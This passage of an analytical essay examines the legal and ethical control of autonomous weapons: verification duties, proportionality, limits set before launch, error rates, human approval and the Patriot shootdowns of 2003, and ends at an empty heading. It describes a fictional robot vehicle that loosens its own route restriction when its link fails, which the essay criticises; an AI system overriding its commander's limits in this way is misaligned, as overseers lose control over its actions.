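If a person has chosen the target, they can finish all four tasks before launch. The ICRC and Sari disagree about what happens when the weapon selects the target.

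The ICRC holds that only people should make legal judgements, so it wants them to do so before they activate the weapon. It therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. It finds support for this in the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mines. Before activating the weapon, commanders must assess every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for changes they could reasonably foresee.

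The user of an autonomous weapon can verify its targets in advance only if the weapon operates under tight limits on area and duration, and the targets' legal status is unlikely to change. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while the army uses it to carry soldiers, and fleeing civilians may be driving similar lorries. The status of people is even harder to verify, because a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises their hands may look to a sensor much like one preparing to shoulder a weapon. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

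Sari objects that when the operator activates the weapon, there is no particular object to confirm. The operator can classify a category of targets, but the weapon must later pick out the individual targets within it. Anyone who insists that only people may make legal assessments must therefore accept either that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, a view a few scholars hold but the ICRC does not, or that a machine may perform part of the duty to verify.

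Article 57 places the obligation on people, but Sari finds nothing in it that stops them from using a machine to carry out the tasks. A weapon that does not fire when a match is too weak gives effect to the presumption of civilian status. Other things being equal, people must still carry out the tasks themselves if they can feasibly do so with greater confidence.

The choice is less stark than Sari makes it. If a commander knows that only lawful targets could set off the weapon, they have in effect verified everything it might hit, without knowing which object that will be. CAPTOR, the deep-water mine that attacked only submarines, came close to meeting this condition. The ICRC's approach works in such places, but not in the area with 500 lorries. There, no assessment before launch could establish that every match is a lawful target, so the commander is relying on the weapon's own check.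 The ICRC would forbid that use, whereas Sari would ask how well the weapon performs the check.

The ICRC's position also contains a tension. The ICRC expects attackers to keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves. The separate duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful also implies that an assessment made at activation can't be final if later information can overturn it.

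Under the ICRC's approach, staff can often spend hours on the assessment, but it is a forecast that becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies. Sari's approach uses fresh information, but the final check may take only seconds, and the weapon usually performs it.

Sari accepts that the law permits a machine to perform all four verification tasks without people if involving them would slow an attack so much that the military advantage "essentially evaporates". The machine would have to reach the required level of certainty, and the military benefit would have to outweigh the likely humanitarian harm. These conditions are demanding because the four tasks include testing the intelligence, which Sari considers hard to automate even at a headquarters. The ICRC's point about choosing another weapon would narrow the exception further.

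Some lawyers would object even if a machine met Sari's conditions. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law better than people do. They point out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. A soldier can verify a target and still decide not to shoot, whereas these weapons would routinely use all the force the law allows. Programmers could make a weapon more cautious than the law requires, but they would be setting a general rule, while Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect the restraint someone chooses to show toward the person in front of them.

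### Weighing civilian harm

Attacking a verified target may still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A radar beside a block of flats matches the Harpy's library just as well as an identical radar in a desert, but the expected civilian harm from attacking it is much greater. Sari concludes that the rule applies only once the weapon has found its target. The same applies to the related duty to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several would bring a similar military advantage, a choice the weapon makes if it ranks targets itself.

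The ICRC wants commanders to ensure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, and concedes that this is particularly hard in cities. Commanders must take into account indirect harm that they can reasonably foresee, such as the effects of damaging infrastructure that civilians depend on. The military advantage of destroying the same kind of object may also be large one day and small the next. If several strikes serve one operation, such as loitering weapons destroying radars to breach an air-defence system, a commander may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. Otherwise, each strike must be justified separately.

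If people can't finish this assessment before activation, Sari sees three ways to comply: return the decision to a person, delegate it to the machine, or program the weapon to break off the attack when civilians may be harmed.

Returning the decision to a person means that the weapon transmits what its sensors detect and waits for an answer. Sari says this will almost certainly slow the attack, but the delay matters much more for some weapons than for others. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, so a one-minute wait would use less than 1 per cent of that time, although the radar might switch off in the meantime. A small drone in its last kilometre has only about 36 seconds. If the enemy has jammed the link, the weapon can't get an answer at all. This option suits a weapon that can circle and has a working connection, but even then the person may see only a camera image that doesn't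 show who is inside a building.

Delegating the decision to the machine would remove the delay. But Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is one of the hardest rules to apply, and considers current AI incapable of the contextual and moral judgements it requires. Faster processing wouldn't solve this, because assessing the value of destroying a target takes an up-to-date picture of the wider battle, which the weapon lacks when it has lost contact with headquarters. Commanders could decide beforehand how much civilian harm to accept for each type of target, but that would turn the judgement into a calculation, a habit that *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces from the Vietnam War to today's AI software. The article also argues that attackers must exhaust their other precautions before and during the proportionality assessment, so a weapon would have to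 check whether striking later or in another way could avoid the harm.

A weapon that breaks off its attack whenever it detects signs of civilians doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Software can detect those signs quickly, but Sari cautions that this rule would severely limit what the weapon can do. The weapon might avoid endangering civilians in some surroundings, but avoiding all damage to civilian property is harder, and a weapon that broke off whenever a house was at risk would be of little use in a town. The rule also doesn't protect people the weapon fails to detect, and an enemy who learned of it could park beside civilians for protection.

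Breaking off still works best when time is short, at least in an offensive strike, because a weapon that runs out of time does not attack. It can also be combined with the first option, so that the weapon asks a person when the link works and there is time to wait, and otherwise breaks off. Holding fire is much more dangerous for a ship under missile attack. If the ship's gun does not fire because a fishing boat is beyond the incoming missile, the crew may lose the ship.

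## Limits set before launch and checks made by the weapon

A person who can't act during an attack may still be able to limit it beforehand, when they have hours to think instead of seconds. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts control measures into three groups: limits on the weapon itself, such as what it may attack and for how long; control over its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out; and supervision by a person who can intervene.

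Limits on the weapon and its surroundings take up no time during the attack, so they still apply when a supervisor would be too slow or the enemy has jammed the link. At a workshop in Stockholm in 2019, experts tested the measures on fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination suited every case. The less a user can predict, observe or control the surroundings of an attack, the tighter the limits on the weapon need to be. The limits also have to compensate if the enemy may cut off the supervisor.

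### Limits on target, area, time and number

The ICRC's current position, published in late 2025, turns these measures into rules that it wants in a treaty.

| Limit | Proposed rule | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only objects that are military by nature | The chance that a matching object is not a lawful target |
| Area and duration | Boundaries on both | Changes between activation and the strike |
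| Number of attacks | A cap for each use of the weapon | The damage a faulty weapon can do |
| Civilian presence | Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Wrong strikes, and harm to people near a lawful target |

A person must also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible. If that isn't feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself, but adds that such a mechanism doesn't by itself satisfy the attacker's duty to take precautions.

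States have agreed to limits like these before. A Hague convention of 1907 required some naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs, exempts some designs with fewer than ten bombs. In those designs, each bomb must detect and attack a single target object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

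Landmines are a less encouraging precedent. Rules agreed in 1996 called for fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. Most states decided that these rules were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned those mines in 1997. Any exclusion zone around an autonomous weapon, like a fence around a minefield, protects civilians only while someone maintains it.

### What the weapon checks before it attacks

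Within these limits, the weapon has to pick out its own targets. Article 36, in a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes, reduces the process to sensing, analysis and force. For a weapon that hunts vehicles, the sequence might look like this, although real designs vary and may omit or reorder steps:

1. A camera, radar or heat sensor detects an object.
2. Software compares the reading with the target profile and calculates a score for how well they match.
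3. The weapon compares the score with a threshold that people set before launch. If the score is too low, it ignores the object and keeps searching.
4. If the weapon has friend-or-foe equipment, it sends out a coded radio query. A valid reply identifies the object as friendly, and the weapon leaves it alone.
5. The weapon checks the permitted area, the time limit, the number of attacks it has already made and any list of protected places, such as hospitals.
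6. If the object passes every check, the weapon attacks. Otherwise it breaks off and, depending on its design, resumes the search, returns or destroys itself.

The boundary check is the simplest of these because it needs only a map, a clock and a position, but it can fail if an enemy feeds the weapon false satellite-navigation signals. The friend-or-foe check mainly protects the attacker's own side. A vehicle that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile, because it may be a civilian lorry with no military transponder or a friendly vehicle whose transponder has broken.

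Most of the difficulty lies in the comparison with the target profile, because a profile never exactly matches the set of things the user wants to hit. Article 36 uses mines as an example. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above about 10 kg, so children and farm animals can set it off as well as soldiers. Most people on foot will not set off an anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kg, but a tractor will.

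A very specific target profile may miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from it. A crude profile catches more objects that nobody meant to attack, so Article 36 wants stricter limits on where a weapon that uses one may operate. For example, if a weapon attacks anything with a hot engine, its commander has to know that civilian cars fit the profile and keep the weapon away from roads where they drive.

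### Why learned features fail in new places

A machine-learning program may pick up features from its training examples that have nothing to do with the target. Suppose that every military truck in the training pictures stands on sand and every civilian truck on tarmac. The program could do well in tests by recognising sand, then mistake civilian trucks on a desert road for military ones. A change of season, camera angle or local make of truck could cause similar errors.

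Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that unrepresentative training data can make a weapon misidentify targets systematically. For example, a weapon that mistakes one local lorry for a troop carrier will probably do the same with the next lorry of that model.

A high confidence threshold may not prevent mistakes. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagines a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has detected an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the image fits the program's model, not how often the program is right. In normal light and on familiar ground, a commander may have good reason to rely on it. In fog, the program might take every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The score could stay at 95 per cent in all these cases, and the weapon would then pass its own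 check even when the target was wrong.

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests combining several kinds of sensor, as Waymo's driverless cars do with cameras, radar and lasers. A cardboard wheel gives off no engine heat, so adding a heat sensor might expose it. But Devitt acknowledges that a resourceful enemy could plant false evidence for several sensors at once.

These are thought experiments, not measured failure rates. Boulanin and colleagues reported in 2020 that software could outperform people at recognising objects only in narrow conditions. AI has improved greatly since then, so their assessment is a poor guide to what the best programs can now recognise. But good results in one place still don't establish how a program will perform in another.

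### Why the place can matter more than the software

Even if the program works as well as it did in tests, the proportion of its matches that are correct depends on what else is in the area, as the earlier example of launchers and lorries showed. The same arithmetic shows what a commander can do about this. Suppose a weapon detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones.

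| | Busy area | Quiet area |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 990 | 10 |
| Correct matches | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong matches | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 49% | 99% |

In the busy area, about half of the vehicles the weapon matches are civilian. To reduce the expected number of wrong matches there to 0.1 through better software alone, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A commander can get the same result with the existing software by using the weapon only in the quiet area.

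Raising the threshold would help, but less. If a stricter setting cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent and detection to 70 per cent, the weapon would on average find 7 of the 10 military vehicles in the busy area and wrongly match about 1 civilian vehicle. Roughly one match in eight would still be wrong, and the weapon would miss three military vehicles.

Restricting where the weapon operates also offers some protection if the software performs worse in use than it did in tests. If fog raised the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent, for example, the weapon would make 2 wrong matches in the quiet area and 198 in the busy one.

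A cap on the number of attacks limits the total damage, but it doesn't make each attack more likely to hit the right target. If the weapon is allowed three strikes and uses them all, an average of about 1.5 would hit civilian vehicles in the busy area at the original error rate, compared with 0.03 in the quiet area.

The time limit matters because civilian traffic in the area may increase. If two more civilian vehicles arrive every minute and none leave, the number of vehicles will rise from 10 to 130 in an hour, and the expected number of wrong matches will rise from 0.1 to 1.3.

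This approach has a military drawback, since the weapon cannot reach an enemy who stays in town. It also fails if the commander misjudges how much civilian traffic there is.

### Testing and legal review

Commanders can estimate error rates only if someone has tested the weapon, and very low rates are hard to demonstrate. If testers show it 300 different civilian vehicles and it makes no false matches, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 vehicles without a false match. The result applies only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test, and an enemy will try to create different conditions.

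Just Security accepts that no testing regime can predict every outcome, particularly against an opponent who adapts. Commanders therefore need to know a weapon's average score and the conditions in which it is likely to fail. They don't have to be programmers, just as they don't have to understand the physics of a bomb.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states that have joined the protocol to review every new weapon and determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers assess the weapon in its normal or expected use, so they need to be able to predict how it will behave in that use.

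The ICRC says that a state must repeat the review if a modification changes how a weapon works or what effects it has, including when machine-learning software changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. A weapon that keeps learning in the field could soon differ from the one the lawyers approved. The organisation Article 36 wants to prohibit any weapon that can alter the conditions under which it applies force. Freezing the software before launch would address much of this concern and keep the test results relevant.

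The ICRC considers legal reviews essential but not a substitute for a treaty, because states disagree about what existing law requires. Australia's review is part of a longer process, which Devitt describes in five stages. First, law and policy constrain the design. Testing, legal review, certification and training come second. The third stage is strategic guidance on which weapons to use and within what parameters. The government must then approve the deployment, and the last stage is a decision on the particular use, including the permitted targets and the rules of engagement.

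### Directives signed in advance

Devitt proposes that the commander put the final limits into an "advance control directive". This document sets out what a weapon may do while nobody can intervene, and the commander who signs it accepts responsibility for the result. Devitt bases the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

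A directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and list which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. Devitt also wants commanders to plan for inaction, for instance by deciding whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded ship if doing so would give away its position.

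Commanders would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, so that they could think carefully before an attack that leaves no time to do so. In simulation, they would slow down fast engagements to work through each decision, and speed up a long underwater patrol to keep their concentration.

The medical comparison also suggests how directives might fail. Devitt reports that care directives often don't improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and conversations held in advance rarely cover what happens. War is at least as hard to predict. Patients also make choices about their own bodies, whereas a commander mostly puts other people at risk.

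Devitt replies that commanders still risk legal liability and lasting moral distress, and that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, knowing it won't alter the instructions they authorised. This reply is reasonable for a torpedo sent to disable a ship, one of Devitt's examples. It is weaker for a search through a town, where the machine could follow its instructions and still mistake a delivery van for a troop carrier.

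### Delegating to the machine

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase for something looser. They would extend mission command to machines. In mission command, an officer states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to work out how to do it. They argue that direct control gives up the speed that autonomy offers and depends on links that an enemy can disrupt.

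Their main example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway because the overall purpose is to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

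Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, which it probably is for an ambulance. It would be a worrying precedent for a weapon, because the vehicle loosened its own restrictions when the link failed. A weapon that did the same might extend its search area to reach a target just outside the boundary. The 1907 rule on naval mines required the opposite response to a loss of control. A military could combine the two approaches by letting a machine choose its own route while keeping every limit on the use of force fixed.

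### Control over a weapon's whole life

Both proposals place much of the human contribution well before the attack. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco makes a broader case for this. She imagines a drone that fires while its operator is still deliberating, and argues that people who ask only whether the operator had control overlook everyone who made earlier choices. Developers designed the software and set its boundaries. Planners decided whether to use such a weapon, and whether to send it over a desert or a city.

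Just Security similarly concludes that a commander's limits can have more effect than a last-minute intervention, and that operators may have the least control of anyone involved. In the vehicle example, moving the weapon to the quiet area removed 99 per cent of the expected wrong matches. An operator in the busy area would have to catch nearly all of them, one at a time, to do as well.

But earlier decisions can't fully replace later ones. In 2018, a UN expert group listed the phases of a weapon's life, from early research to the assessment after an attack. Boulanin and colleagues object to treating all these phases as equally important. They argue that people should start from the specific attack, work out what control it requires, and then build that control into the design, testing and training. Trabucco doesn't claim that the stages together add up to meaningful human control.

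One reason for caution is that circumstances change after launch. Tighter limits reduce this problem but do not remove it. The ICRC accepts that some uncertainty remains even when a predictable weapon is used only against objects, so it also wants a person to be able to intervene.

A different objection is that nobody judges the actual target. Even if limits make it very likely that each vehicle the weapon hits is a lawful target, nobody has considered that particular vehicle and its occupants. The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether the law allows this, but the moral objection doesn't depend on who is right. Boulanin and colleagues share Shany and Shereshevsky's concern that the user loses the discretion to show mercy, and say that programming the weapon to recognise a white flag wouldn't restore it.

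This matters little when the target is an incoming missile with nobody aboard. When the target has people inside, the objection is about dignity, so making the weapon more accurate doesn't resolve it.

Responsibility may also be spread among too many people, which Trabucco calls the "many hands problem". Suppose a weapon attacks civilian lorries of a local model that was missing from its training data. The developer chose the data, the testers passed the weapon, the lawyers approved it and the commander sent it to a region where no one had tested it, so each of them can blame someone else.

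Hepworth and colleagues reply that there is no gap in accountability, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment. They would hold people accountable through the established rules of a military unit. Such a chain exists, but it doesn't show who should answer for the missing lorries. Devitt's directive does more to settle that, because it assigns responsibilities before launch and a named commander signs it. Drawing on medical consent, Devitt adds that a commander who received only part of the relevant information can't be morally responsible for the decision. Under that condition, a commander who wasn't told about the gap in the training data would not be to blame for the strikes it caused.

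## Human approval before firing

Even with strict limits set before launch, nobody judges the particular vehicle that a weapon has found. Requiring a person to approve the target before the weapon fires can restore that judgement, but it protects people only if that person would notice a bad proposal and reject it.

### What makes approval a real check

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) sets three conditions for real control over a particular attack. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know the situation, and be able to question the machine's output instead of simply trusting it. To question the output, the operator needs a source of information other than the machine and the freedom to refuse.

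Project Maven shows why operators need to know a system's weaknesses. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, its image-recognition software was first trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion until staff added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. An analyst who knew where the original images came from could have expected this problem, but would have had little reason to suspect it from a label on a screen alone.

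Independent information is harder to secure, because much targeting software is designed to merge every source into one picture. Davidovic describes how an agent built on a large language model might handle a radar that measures a vehicle's speed at 45 mph and a camera that measures it at 38 mph. The agent could conclude that both sensors are following the same vehicle and show the operator a single track. That conclusion is probably right, but the operator never learns that the sensors disagreed. Such an agent can also decide which sensor to consult next, so it influences what evidence is collected as well as how it is interpreted.

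Davidovic concludes that nobody can justifiably use these agents to merge data for lethal attacks, now or in the foreseeable future. A milder remedy would be to let reviewers open the original feeds, but that would take up the time that merging the data is meant to save.

An operator's freedom to refuse depends partly on rank and blame. An operator who expects punishment for letting a missile through, but not for approving a doubtful shot, will tend to approve. That freedom also depends on what happens if nobody answers. If the weapon fires when the decision window closes without an answer, the operator is supervising the attack rather than approving it.

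An example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. A careful reviewer with independent information recognises 80 per cent of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the right ones.

| Kind of review | Wrong targets approved | Right targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Every proposal, with independent information | 20 | 45 |
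| One proposal in five, with independent information; the rest approved unread | 84 | 9 |
| Every proposal, but using only the machine's picture, so that the reviewer recognises 20 per cent of the errors | 80 | 45 |

The reviewer in the last row checks all 1,000 proposals but has nothing to compare them with, and stops hardly more errors than the reviewer who skips four out of five. Of the two, more time would help only the one who skips proposals.

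### Five levels of control

"In the loop" covers both a person who picks a target and a person who confirms a machine's choice. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) separates the two on a scale adapted from the British roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
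| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks according to the mission's goals | Sets the goals before or at activation |

A human is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4, and out of the loop at level 5.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty that makes levels 1 and 2 the default for all weapons. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules that take account of the weapon's task, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 supervision might be enough for a weapon that only defends a crewed site or vehicle, as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome do. Level 3 might be enough for planned attacks on known targets, because people have already chosen them, or for fast targeting where a person has confirmed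 that there are no civilians. Weapons that loiter, learn or attack in swarms are less predictable, which is a reason to require more human control.

They reject level 5 as incompatible with meaningful human control, although they later left open a narrow exception for weapons confined so tightly in space and time that each targeting decision can still be traced to a person. Their position is stricter than the ICRC's, which asks for supervision only as far as feasible.

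Under the default, whoever wants less human involvement must justify it. That is sensible when nobody knows how a new weapon will behave, but governments would have to agree on every exception, and they have struggled to agree on smaller matters. Other states would also find it hard to check a weapon's level, because the level describes how the weapon is used at a given moment. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that militaries usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, though some appear able to attack without it. Changing a setting might be enough to move such a weapon from level 3 to level 5.

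A higher level doesn't guarantee better control, either. A supervisor with a minute to study one aircraft may exercise more judgement than someone who has to approve a target every second. Amoroso and Tamburrini address this separately, through duties on training and design. Operators would have to learn the limits of machine targeting, and the system would have to show them, in terms they can understand, what data it is processing and why it recommends an attack.

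### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and helped investigate the shootdowns.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, describing "man-in-the-loop" override, a phrase that does not make clear whether an operator must approve firing or can only stop it.

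Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley says that its apparent success made the Army complacent. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

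In March 2003 a Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Bode and Watts, citing the British inquiry, report that the classification criteria covered many such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado did not reply to the friend-or-foe query, and the crew fired on the decision of a 22-year-old officer who had just finished training.

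Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time available at less than ten seconds and cites Hawley, but his *Patriot Wars* doesn't contain that figure. The British inquiry said that the crew had about one minute, and that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. So the Tornado shootdown is a poor example of a decision too fast for any human to make. A minute might have been enough to question the classification, but the crew lacked the training and outside information to do so.

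After this shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Some units switched their launchers to standby and left the rest of the system in automatic mode. The system could still select a target but could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

The precaution failed on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, detected no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F-18.

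Standby had blocked the last step of an automatic attack, but no one had to approve the attack as a separate decision. Changing from standby to ready was therefore enough to let the system fire. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A safeguard is likely to fail when people are busiest if it depends on them remembering a consequence that is hidden from them.

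The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to an attack on a particular track. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes it as a better solution. During the war, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's use, had gone further and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came after that, but Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission.

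American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18 per cent, but 11 cases are too few to predict Patriot's performance elsewhere. The cause of the errors is more informative than the rate, since Hawley reports that similar mistakes recurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

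### What other air-defence crews lacked

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined several disasters in detail. The crews' problems differed, and so did the amount of automation.

| Aircraft | Weapon and deaths | What went wrong with the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes; 290 dead | The crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter, although the system correctly showed whether it was climbing or descending |
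| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk launcher in eastern Ukraine; 298 dead | The launcher operated alone, probably with no link to civilian air-traffic data |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | Iranian Tor-M1; 176 dead | By Iran's account, the operator expected cruise missiles, could not reach superiors and had about ten seconds |

Aegis's longer-range radar was meant to give its operators more time, but the Vincennes was so close to an Iranian airfield that much of this advantage disappeared. The Pentagon's investigators thought combat stress had probably contributed. Bode and Watts add that several senior members of the crew were uncomfortable with the computerised system, which no cruiser had used in combat before.

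In the Iranian case, it is uncertain whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts lean towards manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them. If they are right, a person misidentified the airliner and approved the shot, so human approval did not prevent the shootdown. Holding fire until headquarters answered would have saved the airliner, but the same delay would have let a real cruise missile through.

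Bode and Watts argue that decades of such practice have made a minimal human role seem normal. Officials can say a person controls the weapon even when that person has only a few seconds, little information and no good way to check the computer. The evidence supports this for the crews they studied. But they chose these cases because something had gone wrong, and mistaken attacks that crews stop may never become public, so we can't tell from the cases how often crews stop them.

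*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for earlier causes in how the military buys and develops software. Its cases include the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the ship's crew, but its own review also criticised designers for adding automation without considering the people who had trained on older equipment. An operator can't easily make up for a confusing display during an engagement that lasts a minute.

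### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments, unlike accidents, can show what the same crew would have done without the machine. Much of the military discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, goes back to a 2004 paper by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot. Cummings advised against high levels of automation for complex, time-critical decisions in which the computer could be wrong. Around that time, researchers tested a simple decision aid for redirecting the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missiles. They found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and they saw signs of automation bias.

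In an older experiment that isolated the effect, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics*, 2000). Half had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention, and half had only their instruments. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and warned those with the computer that it was very good but not infallible.

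The researchers then made the computer fail in two ways. Sometimes it missed an event that the instruments showed. Students without a computer responded correctly to 97 per cent of these events, compared with 59 per cent for students with one. At other times the computer gave a wrong prompt that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it about two-thirds of the time. The instruments were independent of the computer and perfectly reliable, and the students had been told to expect errors, but this was not enough to prevent these mistakes.

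Later laboratory work distinguishes several reasons why people follow a wrong prompt. Some check only part of the available information, some see the contradiction but discount it, and others look at the right instrument but fail to take in what it shows. The last failure is a problem for designers of approval procedures, because a log of what the operator opened on the screen would look like evidence of a proper check.

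More recent experiments have used tasks closer to targeting. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two studies with 558 participants in *Scientific Reports*. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilian allies, then had to remember which kind one image was and decide whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their minds. Most did so when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. The participants were students and online volunteers, not soldiers, and had little to rely on except an uncertain memory. An officer who has glimpsed a blurred image for a second is in a similar position, but one with a live video feed might be harder to sway.

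Americans for Responsible Innovation uses Cummings's work to argue that automation bias grows as decisions get faster. That is plausible. The simulator and robot studies both show that people defer to machines, but neither compared short reviews with long ones, so they don't show how many extra seconds would stop people from deferring.

Deferring to the machine can also be sensible when time is short. If a hurried operator is right 60 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, the operator will make fewer mistakes by agreeing with it. But an operator who always agrees catches none of the machine's mistakes, so the approval step adds only a delay and a person to blame.

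### Training and better displays

Greater familiarity with AI may reduce automation bias. Also in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more without improving their judgement. However, the participants were members of the public, and the experiment compared people with different backgrounds instead of training them.

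People seem to learn more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them. Laboratory research has found that users change their behaviour more after an aid makes mistakes than after it gives a run of good advice. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases in which the system is wrong. The Army's inquiry after the shootdowns criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", which taught crews to complete a procedure instead of questioning a target.

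Hawley's team tested a different course, with experienced instructors and repeated, deliberate practice, on soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal reports positive results on all the team's criteria but gives no error rates. Units could afterwards get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught and kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley says reaching even a competent level takes several years of full-time work.

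Better displays can help too. After the Vincennes disaster, a seven-year research project led the Navy to redesign parts of the Aegis interface to remove obvious sources of error. But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Hawley found that after every change to Patriot's design, crews needed more training to learn how the system now behaved.

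Operators' attention is another limit. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Requiring approval can help a little, since it gives operators a regular task instead of having them watch for rare faults. But if nearly every proposal is right, approving them may become as monotonous as watching.

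### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

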